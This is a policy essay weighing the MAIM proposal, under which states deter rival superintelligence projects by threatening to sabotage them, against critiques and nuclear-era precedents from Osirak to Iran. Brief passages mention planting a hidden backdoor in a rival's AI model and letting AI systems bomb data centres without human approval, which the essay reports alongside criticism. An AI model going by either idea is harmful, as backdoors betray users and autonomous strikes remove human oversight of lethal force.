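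The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other would survive to strike back. Under MAIM, the threat is to attack first, before the rival's project succeeds. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, criticises the MAIM paper for blurring a prediction with a recommendation. The prediction is that great powers will sabotage each other's projects whether or not anyone announces it, and the recommendation is that they explain the threat to each other and keep their own projects easy to attack.

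### What states would announce

The sabotage would escalate in stages, according to *Refining MAIM* (2025), an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. Espionage would come first, then covert sabotage such as degrading a training run, then open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI.

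In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that explaining the escalation ladder in advance would leave states with less to misunderstand. Suppose a Chinese cyberattack corrupts an American training run. If both governments know the ladder, Washington can take the attack as a warning that China will go further if that project continues. If they don't, Washington may mistake the attack for the first move in a war over Taiwan.

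Besides the ladder, states would announce which national interests a rival's AI project could threaten and which kinds of project worry them most. They would keep discussing the limits as the technology changed. They would also find ways to check each other's data centres, so that nobody attacked one that only ran a consumer chatbot, and would build large data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people.

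A state that followed the plan would be fairly open about how it would escalate but much less open about when it would start. The paper lists some critical capabilities in its appendix, including sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research, but doesn't define a precise red line. Hendrycks later gave a more concrete example, thousands of AIs doing AI research with no people involved, which he calls an "intelligence recursion". States could also keep their techniques and first targets secret. For cyberattacks they would have to, because a defender who knows which vulnerability will be used can fix it.

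### MIRI's seven conditions

MIRI tests the plan against seven conditions for successful deterrence. The conditions are based partly on the work of Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND and a critic of MAIM.

1. A state can't do the unwanted thing without crossing the red line.
2. The other side can monitor the red line.
3. The other side can communicate the red line clearly.
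4. Its ability to carry out the threat is credible.
5. Its will to carry out the threat is credible.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the target could gain.
7. The target responds to costs and benefits.

MIRI's biggest objection is to the red line, fully automated research, which comes so late that a rival would have very little time to react. States could also approach it by salami slicing, letting AI do slightly more of the research each month so that no single increase would justify an attack.

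Moving the line earlier causes a different problem, because general-purpose models improve at many things together. A model trained to be better at programming will probably be better at AI research too, and a line early enough to catch that model would also catch ordinary commercial development, which MAIM is supposed to leave alone.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, under most projections, an intelligence recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for a rival to disrupt it. If that is wrong, they say, the inspections that MAIM encourages would let states commit to earlier red lines. But this doesn't solve the salami problem, since a recursion that builds up over years may have no obvious beginning.

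### Can a rival see the line being crossed?

A foreign government has to judge a rival's AI capabilities from a distance, when even the developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do. Developers can also make a trained model considerably more capable by refining it or building better software around it.

Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), gives four reasons to expect mistakes. First, spies can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms, which are harder to see, may matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost far less to develop than its American counterparts, and senior American officials said they were surprised. Second, a breakthrough may come faster than intelligence agencies can report it. Third, research goes on in a dozen or more laboratories,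 some with several sites. Finally, spying is provocative, because an agent who can tell how close a project is to superintelligence can probably also steal its methods.

American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a race to superintelligence, or they might miss a real bid for superintelligence that used a new design. To illustrate with invented numbers, if one large project in twenty were a real bid, and an agency raised the alarm over 90 per cent of the real bids and 10 per cent of the other projects, about two-thirds of its alarms would be false.

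Arnold fears that this uncertainty could lead either side to attack first, because each knows that the other may attack if it believes a breakthrough is near. A declared doctrine of sabotage would give both sides more reason to fear an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM.

### Using threats to win inspections

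Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. MIRI calls this circular because a state can't credibly threaten to attack a project for crossing a line unless it can detect the crossing, which may require the inspections that the threat was supposed to secure.

One solution MIRI considers is to threaten harmless AI projects, or targets outside AI, until the rival lets inspectors in. It calls this a seemingly unprecedented form of blackmail that states would have reason to resist. Anything the inspectors learned would also need careful checking.

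Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence can start with what each state can do alone and grow into a system of verification. In their account, espionage gives each state a rough picture of its rival's AI projects, which supports a rough threat, and both sides then accept better checks because they prefer them to an all-out race. This would work if the initial intelligence were good enough. China's may have been in 2025, since security at American laboratories was poor. Arnold thinks Chinese laboratories are harder to infiltrate, so the United States would start with worse intelligence.

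A state could also announce that it would sabotage any very large data centre whose owner refused inspection. Refusal is easy to observe, but the data centre might contain nothing dangerous, and the owner might have refused only to protect trade secrets. I expect most governments would see such a threat as a bluff until someone carried it out.

### How vague can the line be?

Of MIRI's conditions, Hendrycks and Khoja most directly dispute the one about clear communication. They point out that American generals have suggested a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive, and that no rival seems eager to test the threshold. Delaney similarly argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that although nobody has defined exactly what a Russian jet must do before a NATO country shoots it down, Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that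 nobody would ever shoot.

In these cases it is easy to stay well clear of the line, because a pilot can turn back early. Keeping a distance is harder for an AI developer, since almost any improvement to a leading model brings the developer closer to automated research. A developer that doesn't know where the line is must either give up useful work to be safe or carry on until something happens. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threshold as vague as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) wouldn't shape anyone's expectations.

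They say that if all other communication fails, the first acts of sabotage will show the rival that it has gone too far, and that sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who did it. These claims are hard to reconcile, because when a training run fails for no obvious reason, engineers look for a bug. They can take the failure as a warning only if they recognise it as sabotage and have some idea who objected and to what. An anonymous attack can slow a project down, but it conveys little unless the saboteur also gets in touch, perhaps privately.

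### Denial or delay?

The plan relies mainly on deterrence by denial, so its success depends largely on whether sabotage would make a project fail. MIRI doubts that it would. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference eventually and go back to an earlier saved version. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges, but it probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have. AI chips vary in type and are spread across different buildings and operators, and an operator who spots an attack can turn off the power.

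Missile strikes face a similar difficulty. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He and two RAND colleagues had been among the first to criticise the plan, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025).

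Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and too hot to put underground easily. Powerful states could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could protect itself against these threats, but only by spending time and money it needs for the race. Delaney adds a cheaper method. China could plant a hidden backdoor in an American model, or merely claim to have done so, and the Pentagon might no longer trust the model with anything important.

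The difference between failure and delay has a large effect on the deterrence condition. If sabotage takes away only a share d of the gain G, and the loss C and the estimated chance of a stop p are as before, the target holds back when

p > G / (dG + C)

With G = 10 and C = 5, the cut-off is 0.67 if sabotage destroys the whole gain (d = 1). If it destroys only half (d = 0.5), the cut-off rises to 1, so even certain sabotage would only make the target break even. The saboteur could bring the cut-off back to 0.67 by doubling C to 10, but would have to do so through punishment. This is why MIRI expects MAIM to slide from sabotaging AI projects towards attacking other things, with a much higher risk of war.

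The share d could be very small if both sides used sabotage, because a country that is six months ahead keeps that lead if each side delays the other by a year.

MIRI has observed two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which people play the governments and companies in an imagined AI race. The American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other in secret. Both sides' projects slowed but continued, and MIRI's analyst had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stopped AI development.

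This is weak evidence, and the analyst acknowledges that the sample is limited. It is one participant's recollection, with no count of the games and no record of how they differed. In a tabletop exercise, the effect of a cyberattack on a data centre also depends on what the designers or the referee think it would be, so the result may only show that they share MIRI's doubts. Because the players used covert sabotage, the games didn't test whether a threat announced beforehand would have kept anyone from racing.

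Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can be useful even if a determined rival carries on. The threat may push the rival towards less risky methods and force it to spend money on protection. They add that a rival that ignores every warning reveals its intentions, and other states can then consider "sober next steps". This claim is more modest than the original one. The next steps are presumably near the top of the escalation ladder.

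Covert sabotage may also get harder. If better surveillance and cyber defences made AI projects very resistant to it, only the threat of missile attack would remain, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls that situation dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and his colleagues therefore ask states not to harden their data centres too much, but a government that has just read a rival's plan for attacking them may be reluctant to agree.

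### Would anyone carry it out?

A state considering an attack on another nuclear power's data centres knows that it could start a war. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might decide they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Most people also see training an AI model as normal commercial activity and bombing a data centre as an outrage.

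Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms follow strategic realities, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. A state can show that it is serious by escalating one step at a time. This matters especially for China, which, Delaney recalls, has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them.

A public threat can also provoke a public counter-threat. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States commits in advance to massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, protects its data centres and hides its research progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without good coordination over red lines. If the United States adopted this strategy after China had announced that it would sabotage an American bid for superintelligence, both governments would be committed to their threats, and neither could back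 down without some loss of face.

### Is the threat worth heeding?

The last two of MIRI's conditions concern how the target weighs its options. If a government believes that the winner will dominate the world and the loser may not survive, almost no threatened delay is painful enough to make it stop. Rehman and colleagues similarly argue that a state loses about as much by halting its programme as by having a rival destroy it, because the programme is gone in both cases, so it may as well continue and risk sabotage.

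A threatened state would have a better reason to stop its AI project if its rival stopped too. Delaney thinks China would probably accept limits on its own AI in return for American restraint, since a government frightened enough to attack data centres is likely to fear superintelligence in general. A threat of sabotage needs to come with a promise to accept such limits, and that promise would have to be at least as public and as easy to check as the threat.

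No one knows whether leaders would weigh the risks so coolly. MIRI points out that governments are often risk-averse, which favours deterrence, because a high enough chance of losing a huge investment or starting a war may put them off even when the gamble looks worthwhile on average. But uncertainty can also make people assume the worst. Neither the United States nor China seems content to come second, and governments may let private companies race ahead for fear of losing their chance to win.

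Delaney has made an overall estimate for the case in which the United States leads. He thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to be almost powerless if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he puts the chance that Chinese sabotage will delay American AI by at least six months at 60 per cent. If that happens, he sees a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three happen. The inputs are one analyst's judgements. The estimate also includes cases in which actual sabotage causes the delay, so a threat alone would presumably be less likely to work.

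### Is racing any safer?

Hendrycks and Khoja think that many complaints about MAIM are really about the race to superintelligence. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might start a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. Intelligence agencies already spy on foreign technology, and military cyber units already prepare to attack it. On this view, the danger exists whether or not anyone publishes a doctrine, and a known escalation ladder at least gives both sides a chance to stop before the most severe steps. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), another MIRI report, also says that mutual threats of sabotage may arise by default, though they would be stable only if each side could see enough of what the other was doing and was able to sabotage it.

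MAIM's defenders are right that the alternative isn't a peaceful race, and it is unfair to compare MAIM with one. But their argument assumes that governments are already afraid, and Mazarr sees little sign of this. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small, uneven steps, with no single moment that gives one country an overwhelming advantage. American officials assume they are ahead, he says, and most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. Delaney likewise reports that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's methods will lead to superintelligence. Both are American accounts of Chinese opinion, so they are weak evidence of how Beijing would react to a threat.

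If Mazarr is right, a declared threat of sabotage could create some of the fear it is meant to manage. Delaney's advice to people who want MAIM to work includes making China more aware of, and more worried about, the risks of racing to superintelligence. A government that isn't worried about those risks won't make such threats or take a rival's very seriously.

Mazarr proposes that the two countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that each protect and disperse its own data centres so that an attack would achieve little. He admits that there is too little trust for promises alone to solve the problem. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to deter conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient. Under MAIM, by contrast, a state that fortifies its data centres may look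 as if it is preparing a bid for AI dominance. The same fortifications could therefore reassure or alarm a rival, depending on which doctrine the two governments had published.

### Threats that both sides have agreed to

Some proposals would make the threat part of a treaty. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, called in *TIME* magazine for an international moratorium on frontier AI development. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement broke the moratorium, member countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" (quoted by MIRI).

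MIRI published a much more detailed draft in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need its approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025), or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would have physical access to the chips.

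The plan from Scher and colleagues states its limit as a number, so it is clearer than MAIM about where the limit lies, but it is vaguer about enforcement. It describes enforcement only as diplomacy and sanctions, followed if necessary by other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. Those other means would presumably include airstrikes.

The number would also go out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after about four years, a capability that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²², the level at which monitoring begins. They therefore also want to restrict research into better algorithms, which is much harder to monitor than chips. They admit that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

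Publishing a plan to halt AI projects would achieve more if the plan enforced an agreed rule. Governments would negotiate the inspections before anyone had to rely on the threat, which removes the circularity that MIRI found in MAIM. A leader who halts a project could tell the public that the country is keeping its word, which is less humiliating than giving in to a foreign ultimatum. Rehman and colleagues call MAIM's threats "unilateral and coercive", while Hendrycks and Khoja call them self-defence. A signed text would make it easier for other countries to tell enforcement from aggression, because they could compare a threat with the agreed terms.

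These advantages apply only to countries that sign. For a country that stays out, the coalition's rule is only a declared threat, though a more credible one because both superpowers make it. If the United States or China broke the treaty, its main enforcer would be the other superpower, which would still fear nuclear war.

AI Futures Project calls its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, and if the deal collapses, each side destroys the other's new computing power. To make this possible without a war, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, China would build its own in Canada, and each would hold kill switches for the other's, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

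Under Plan A, each side's ability to carry out the threat is about as credible as anyone could make it, but its willingness remains doubtful. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that nuclear deterrence keeps the peace because neither side wants to start the destruction. Plan A needs the victim of a violation to start it, knowing that it will lose its own data centres too. By 2040 it might also have to destroy the factories and robots that could rebuild them, which would be most of the physical economy. China would have a further reason to hesitate, because the destruction would leave it much weaker relative to the United States. In the scenario, it has a little over half as much computing power as the United States by 2040, but would have only a tenth as much if both sides carried out the threat, since each side's protected reserve is based on what it had before the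 deal.

The victim might also have very little time to decide before it was too late. Plan A pauses software progress while the stock of chips keeps growing. Forethought calculates from the plan's figures that a runaway improvement in AI that would have taken a year could take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

Forethought's suggested fix is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without waiting for human approval. This would make the published promise far easier to believe because, as Schelling recommended, it would leave the state making the threat no choice about carrying it out. The doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove* works the same way. But Friedman warns in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that deliberately vulnerable data centres may invite seizure or a pre-emptive attack,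 or be rapidly destroyed in a false alarm. With an automatic system, nobody would be in a position to notice the mistake.

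## What happened when states declared or hid plans to stop nuclear programmes?

Governments have threatened, sabotaged and bombed each other's nuclear programmes since the 1940s, announcing some of these plans and hiding others. This history is the closest precedent for how states react when a rival tries to stop a technology they want, but it contains few cases. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 Belfer Center policy brief by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, counted only three targeted attacks on nuclear sites, excluding bombings during the Iran–Iraq War and the 1991 Gulf War. Norwegian saboteurs attacked a heavy water plant in German-occupied Norway in 1942–43, and Israel bombed reactor sites in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Israel announced the strike in Iraq the next day but didn't admit the one in Syria for more than ten years.

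### Osirak and the policy Israel announced

In 1975 France agreed to supply Iraq with a 70-megawatt research reactor, Osirak. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, would monitor the reactor. But Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice-president, said publicly that buying it was the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon, according to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*.

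Before it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, Israel tried to stop the project by other means. Bennett Ramberg's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*, published by the Arms Control Association, describes talks with France, leaks to the press and a public warning that failed diplomacy could bring "other actions". Israel also secretly used sabotage and assassination. Explosions damaged the reactor core in a French warehouse in April 1979, and assassins killed three scientists working on Osirak. France and Iraq continued the project. They knew Israel objected, but its public warning didn't specify what Israel would do or when.

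On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the Iraqi reactor before it had started operating. The next day Israel announced that under no circumstances would it allow an enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction against its people. Its ambassador sent the announcement to the UN in the *Letter dated 8 June 1981 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (UN Security Council, 1981). The policy became known as the Begin Doctrine, after Prime Minister Menachem Begin, and Israel has followed it ever since, according to Fields in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*.

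In the announcement, the Israeli government also explained the timing. It expected the reactor to start up in July or September, and said no Israeli cabinet could contemplate bombing it after that, because the attack would have spread lethal fallout over Baghdad. This was a good justification for acting in June, but it also gave any other country with a half-built reactor reason to think it would be safer from attack once the reactor was running.

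Israel made its policy explicit only after the strike, so the case shows how Iraq responded to an attack and a declaration together, but not whether a clear threat would have deterred it.

### Did Iraq's programme slow down or grow?

Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, drew on new Iraqi sources, including interviews with scientists. She found that the attack forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route to a bomb, but also triggered a secret weapons programme that hadn't existed before. Iraq's efforts before the attack had been "both directionless and disorganized". Ten years after it, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon.

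Reiter puts the programme at 400 scientists and $400 million before the attack, and 7,000 scientists and $10 billion afterwards. In September 1981 Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist whom he had imprisoned, and told him that Iraq needed a deterrent against Israel. He said that Iraq's goal from that day was to recover from the bombing and build a nuclear weapon in secret.

After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty on the advice of Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading scientist in its nuclear programme. Inspectors could then keep confirming that Osirak was a ruin while the real work went on elsewhere. "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them," Jafar argued. The KGB taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise their buildings, and to fit walls that would blow away in an explosion and leave the structure standing. This is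 the clearest example of an open attack driving a nuclear programme into hiding.

Many people have nevertheless regarded the raid as a success. Former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak said in 2002 that it had delayed Iraq by as much as 15 years. Reiter considers Jeremy Tamsett's version of this view the best argued. Tamsett argues that Osirak would have produced plutonium, and that without the reactor Iraq had to enrich uranium, which raised problems it never overcame. Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991.

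The dispute depends heavily on how much plutonium Osirak could have made. Reiter collects estimates that differ by a factor of 25. The last column below shows how long the reactor would have taken to produce 5 kg at each estimated rate. That amount is enough only for the most sophisticated miniaturised bomb, which Iraq may not have been able to build.

| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
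|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months |
| Tamsett | 25 kg | 2.4 months |

Iraq would also have had to deceive the French technicians who worked at the site every day. Diverting enough plutonium for one weapon would have meant moving highly radioactive uranium rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times, and France could have stopped supplying fuel if it noticed the diversion. Reiter adds that Iraq would probably have had no weapon by 1991 even if Israel had not bombed Osirak, because Iraqi scientists still hadn't solved several bomb design problems that they would have faced with either plutonium or enriched uranium.

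That seems the stronger argument, although it doesn't prove that the raid caused all the growth that followed. Iraq was at war with Iran for most of the 1980s, which gave Saddam another reason to want a bomb. Ramberg notes that he had been telling aides since at least 1978 that he needed nuclear weapons to confront Israel. The CIA concluded in *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983) that the strike was a significant setback but probably hadn't changed Iraq's long-range ambitions. The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear ambitions* (2021) reports that State Department analysts had already suggested in August 1981 that it might have heightened Iraqi interest in a weapon. These views are compatible if Saddam had always wanted a bomb and the raid persuaded him to organise and pay for one.

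The programme ended only after another war. Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, and after its defeat UN inspectors found and dismantled what the bombers had missed. Braut-Hegghammer (2016) argues in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* that Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if it had not invaded. But according to a summary by Carpenter and Grufman (2011), in *Where we mine academic/industry writing on nukes so you don't have to*, she considers Iraq a special case and a poor guide to how an attack would affect another country's programme.

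### The strike Israel didn't announce

Syria had 26 years' notice of Israel's Begin Doctrine and apparently built a reactor anyway. Syria denied it, but the IAEA said in 2011 that the building Israel had bombed was "very likely" a reactor, according to VOA News' *Israel Admits to 2007 Strike on Suspected Syrian Nuclear Site* (2018). The declared policy therefore seems not to have deterred Syria, although it may have led Syria to build in secret. It may also have deterred other governments from starting a programme, but that would be hard to detect because there would be no reactor to find.

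Israeli jets destroyed the site, in the Deir ez-Zor region, on 6 September 2007. Israel's general policy was public, but this time it kept the policy's application to Syria secret. It barred its officials from discussing the operation for over a decade, according to The New Arab's *Israel admits to 2007 strike on Syria nuclear reactor* (2018), and censored press reports, according to DW's *Israel admits bombing Syria 'nuclear site' in 2007* (2018).

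Syria didn't retaliate, perhaps because Israel's silence made restraint easier. The political scientist Austin Carson shows in *Secret Wars* (2018) that rivals often hide a clash that both know about, because publicity would increase the pressure on each to escalate. In the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones, and Washington knew but kept quiet. An Israeli announcement would have forced President Bashar al-Assad to choose between striking back and looking weak. Without one, he could play down what had happened. Kurizaki similarly argues that a target can yield more easily to a private threat, though in Syria's case the attack had already taken place.

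The argument is plausible, but Syria had other reasons for restraint. Its armed forces were much weaker than Israel's, and a loud complaint would have drawn attention to a reactor it had hidden from inspectors. Iraq didn't retaliate for Israel's openly announced strike in 1981 either, probably because it was busy fighting Iran. So a target with good enough reasons for restraint may hold back even after a public attack.

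Silence also doesn't explain why Syria never rebuilt the reactor. Ramberg thinks a strike can end a programme when the target lacks the scientific capacity to start again. Iraq had that capacity, whereas North Koreans had engineered Syria's reactor.

Secrecy also let Israel choose when to use the strike as a warning. In March 2018 the military released cockpit video, and its chief of staff, Gadi Eisenkot, spoke of the strike's message to Israel's enemies. Uzi Rabi, an Iran specialist at Tel Aviv University, told PBS that the confirmation might be a warning to Iran (*Israeli military confirms it hit Syrian nuclear site in 2007*, 2018). By then the risk of Syrian retaliation was presumably much lower. Most observers had long assumed Israel was responsible, so the admission added official confirmation and detail to a threat Iran already knew about.

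### The attack on China that never happened

In the early 1960s President Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing China's nuclear facilities or sending covert paramilitary teams against them. They kept these ideas from the public but discussed preventive military action with senior Taiwanese officials, according to the National Security Archive (2001), summarising Burr and Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). In July 1963 Kennedy also had his envoy Averell Harriman sound out the Soviet leadership about China's programme. Historians disagree over whether he had a joint military strike in mind.

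Meanwhile, a State Department study reached the calmer conclusion that "present policies require no change". Even with intercontinental missiles, China would remain far weaker than the United States, and the main military problems would still be border clashes and revolutionary wars. Secretary of State Dean Rusk received the study favourably, according to The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017). China tested its first bomb in October 1964, and the United States didn't attack.

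The secret planning can't have done much to deter China. Chinese leaders may have feared an American attack anyway, but Washington hadn't told them what would provoke one or how to avoid it. But secrecy also made the plan easy to drop. If Kennedy had committed himself publicly, as he did over Cuba in 1962, President Johnson would have had to choose between going to war and breaking Kennedy's promise.

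A public threat might still have slowed China down, but that seems unlikely because China had a strong motive for wanting a bomb and had already worked on one for years. American officials became less worried as they studied the problem. A government that isn't sure how dangerous a rival's AI project is may also become less worried as it studies the project.

### The plan that leaked

Secrecy gives a state less freedom if the plan leaks. Around the turn of 2002, the Bush administration sent Congress the Nuclear Posture Review, a classified review of its nuclear forces. The public got a three-page foreword and some briefing slides, according to Tri-Valley CAREs (2025), a group critical of American nuclear weapons policy. In March 2002 the *Los Angeles Times* obtained the contents. Its article *Secret Plan Outlines the Unthinkable* reported that the Pentagon had orders to prepare contingency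 plans for using nuclear weapons against at least seven countries: Russia, China, Iraq, Iran, North Korea, Libya and Syria.

This came out six months after the September 11 attacks and soon after President Bush had called Iraq, Iran and North Korea an "axis of evil". Russia and China demanded explanations, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear plan changes calculus of deterrence*, and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had to defend the review just as he was meeting his Russian counterpart. American officials had privately briefed Russian leaders on it in January, but this evidently didn't prevent a public row in March, perhaps because the Russian government now had to respond in front of its own people.

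Officials then tried to offer the reassurance missing from the leak. Secretary of State Colin Powell told a Senate subcommittee that nobody could conclude from the document that the United States had become more likely to use nuclear weapons. Former Clinton administration officials told the Arms Control Association that the review differed only modestly from the previous one, in 1994. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Meltdown of the Nuclear Critics* also argued that critics had overreacted, since earlier administrations had been moving in the same direction.

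Officials had said that the review didn't change nuclear policy, but military planners drew up options for striking regional states, and these options entered the strategic war plan on 1 March 2003. The Federation of American Scientists' *White House Guidance Led to New Nuclear Strike Plans Against Proliferators* used an internal document to show this. This second disclosure undermined the reassurances that officials had given after the first.

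The document had no obvious consistent effect on the countries it named. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, but only after a confrontation with Washington over a suspected uranium programme. Libya gave up its nuclear programme that December. Syria built a reactor, which Israel bombed. Each government had its own disputes with the United States, and the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 surely frightened them more than press coverage of the document did.

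The damage traceable to the leak is mostly diplomatic. A government that publishes a plan can choose the date, warn its allies and explain what the countries concerned must do to stay safe. When a plan leaks, readers may get the list of targets without any of that. An official writing a secret plan to shut down AI systems would be wise to assume that the companies and countries in it will one day read it.

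### Iran after the strikes

Iran has faced public threats, covert sabotage and open attack, roughly in that order. In September 2012 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, held up a drawing of a bomb at the United Nations and drew a red line across it. The line marked the point at which Iran would have enough uranium enriched to about 20 per cent to make a bomb if it enriched the material further. Over the next year Iran converted some of its 20 per cent uranium into a form suitable for reactor fuel and stayed below the limit.

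The public red line seems to have worked, though Iran also had its own reasons to hold back, as it wanted fuel for a research reactor and relief from sanctions. It helped that the line limited an amount of material, which inspectors could measure and Iran could easily avoid exceeding. The line didn't forbid installing centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and Iran kept doing so.

Covert attacks did little more than delay Iran's nuclear programme. Ramberg wrote in 2012 that cyberattacks on the systems that ran its centrifuges seemed to have set the programme back by only months, and that the assassination of scientists appeared to have made no material difference.

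Iran later accepted strict limits in a 2015 agreement with the United States and other powers. Fields points out that President Trump withdrew from it in 2018 while the IAEA was certifying that Iran had complied. This illustrates the assurance problem, because American pressure returned even though Iran had done what the agreement required. The same year, Netanyahu warned that Israel would "never let Iran develop nuclear weapons", according to SpaceWar. Iran eventually enriched uranium to 60 per cent, close to the purity needed for a weapon.

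Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined during the 12-day campaign. Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. Before the strikes, IAEA inspectors had visited Iranian facilities almost daily. Afterwards, Iran kept them away from the bombed sites at Fordow, Isfahan and Natanz, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

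The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in late February 2026. The heaviest fighting had eased by April, but talks on limiting Iran's nuclear work never got going. By June the IAEA was reporting that it couldn't carry out its inspection duties in Iran, according to the Associated Press' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026). In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council.

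In a report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA still couldn't locate or verify 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium, or another 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels. Its inspectors had also never been inside an enrichment plant at Isfahan, which diplomats believe is in a network of tunnels. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access to nuclear sites* (Weiss, 2026) reports that Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025 and that inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing started. If the diplomats are right, Iran had begun moving enrichment underground before the strikes, which then ended access for the inspectors who could have reported on it.

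Iran says it shut inspectors out because it has no duty to accept full monitoring under threat of attack. It also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes, and both campaigns did follow IAEA findings. Iran may have other motives, such as hiding how much damage it suffered or holding back access to use in negotiations. In early November the US State Department offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, which would not have encouraged Iran to let inspectors in.

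It is unknown whether the strikes stopped Iran from building a bomb or hastened its efforts. Braut-Hegghammer's 2011 brief suggested that an attack could make a country with little nuclear infrastructure give up, but could spur on one as advanced as Iran. According to Stephen N R, in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb while inspectors are kept out?*, Iranian officials have raised the prospect since the strikes of enriching uranium to 90 per cent, which is weapons-grade. This may be a bargaining threat, and no one outside Iran can check.

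### How AI differs

The IAEA once knew the size of Iran's uranium stock to within a fraction of a kilogram, which made a numerical red line possible. AI laboratories have no comparable stock to measure. Much of what outsiders know about frontier AI comes from the products companies release and the test results they publish, mostly by choice. A threatened company could stop publishing without having to hide any buildings. If a plan frightened developers, governments might therefore lose information about AI projects faster than they lost information about Iran's nuclear sites after the bombing.

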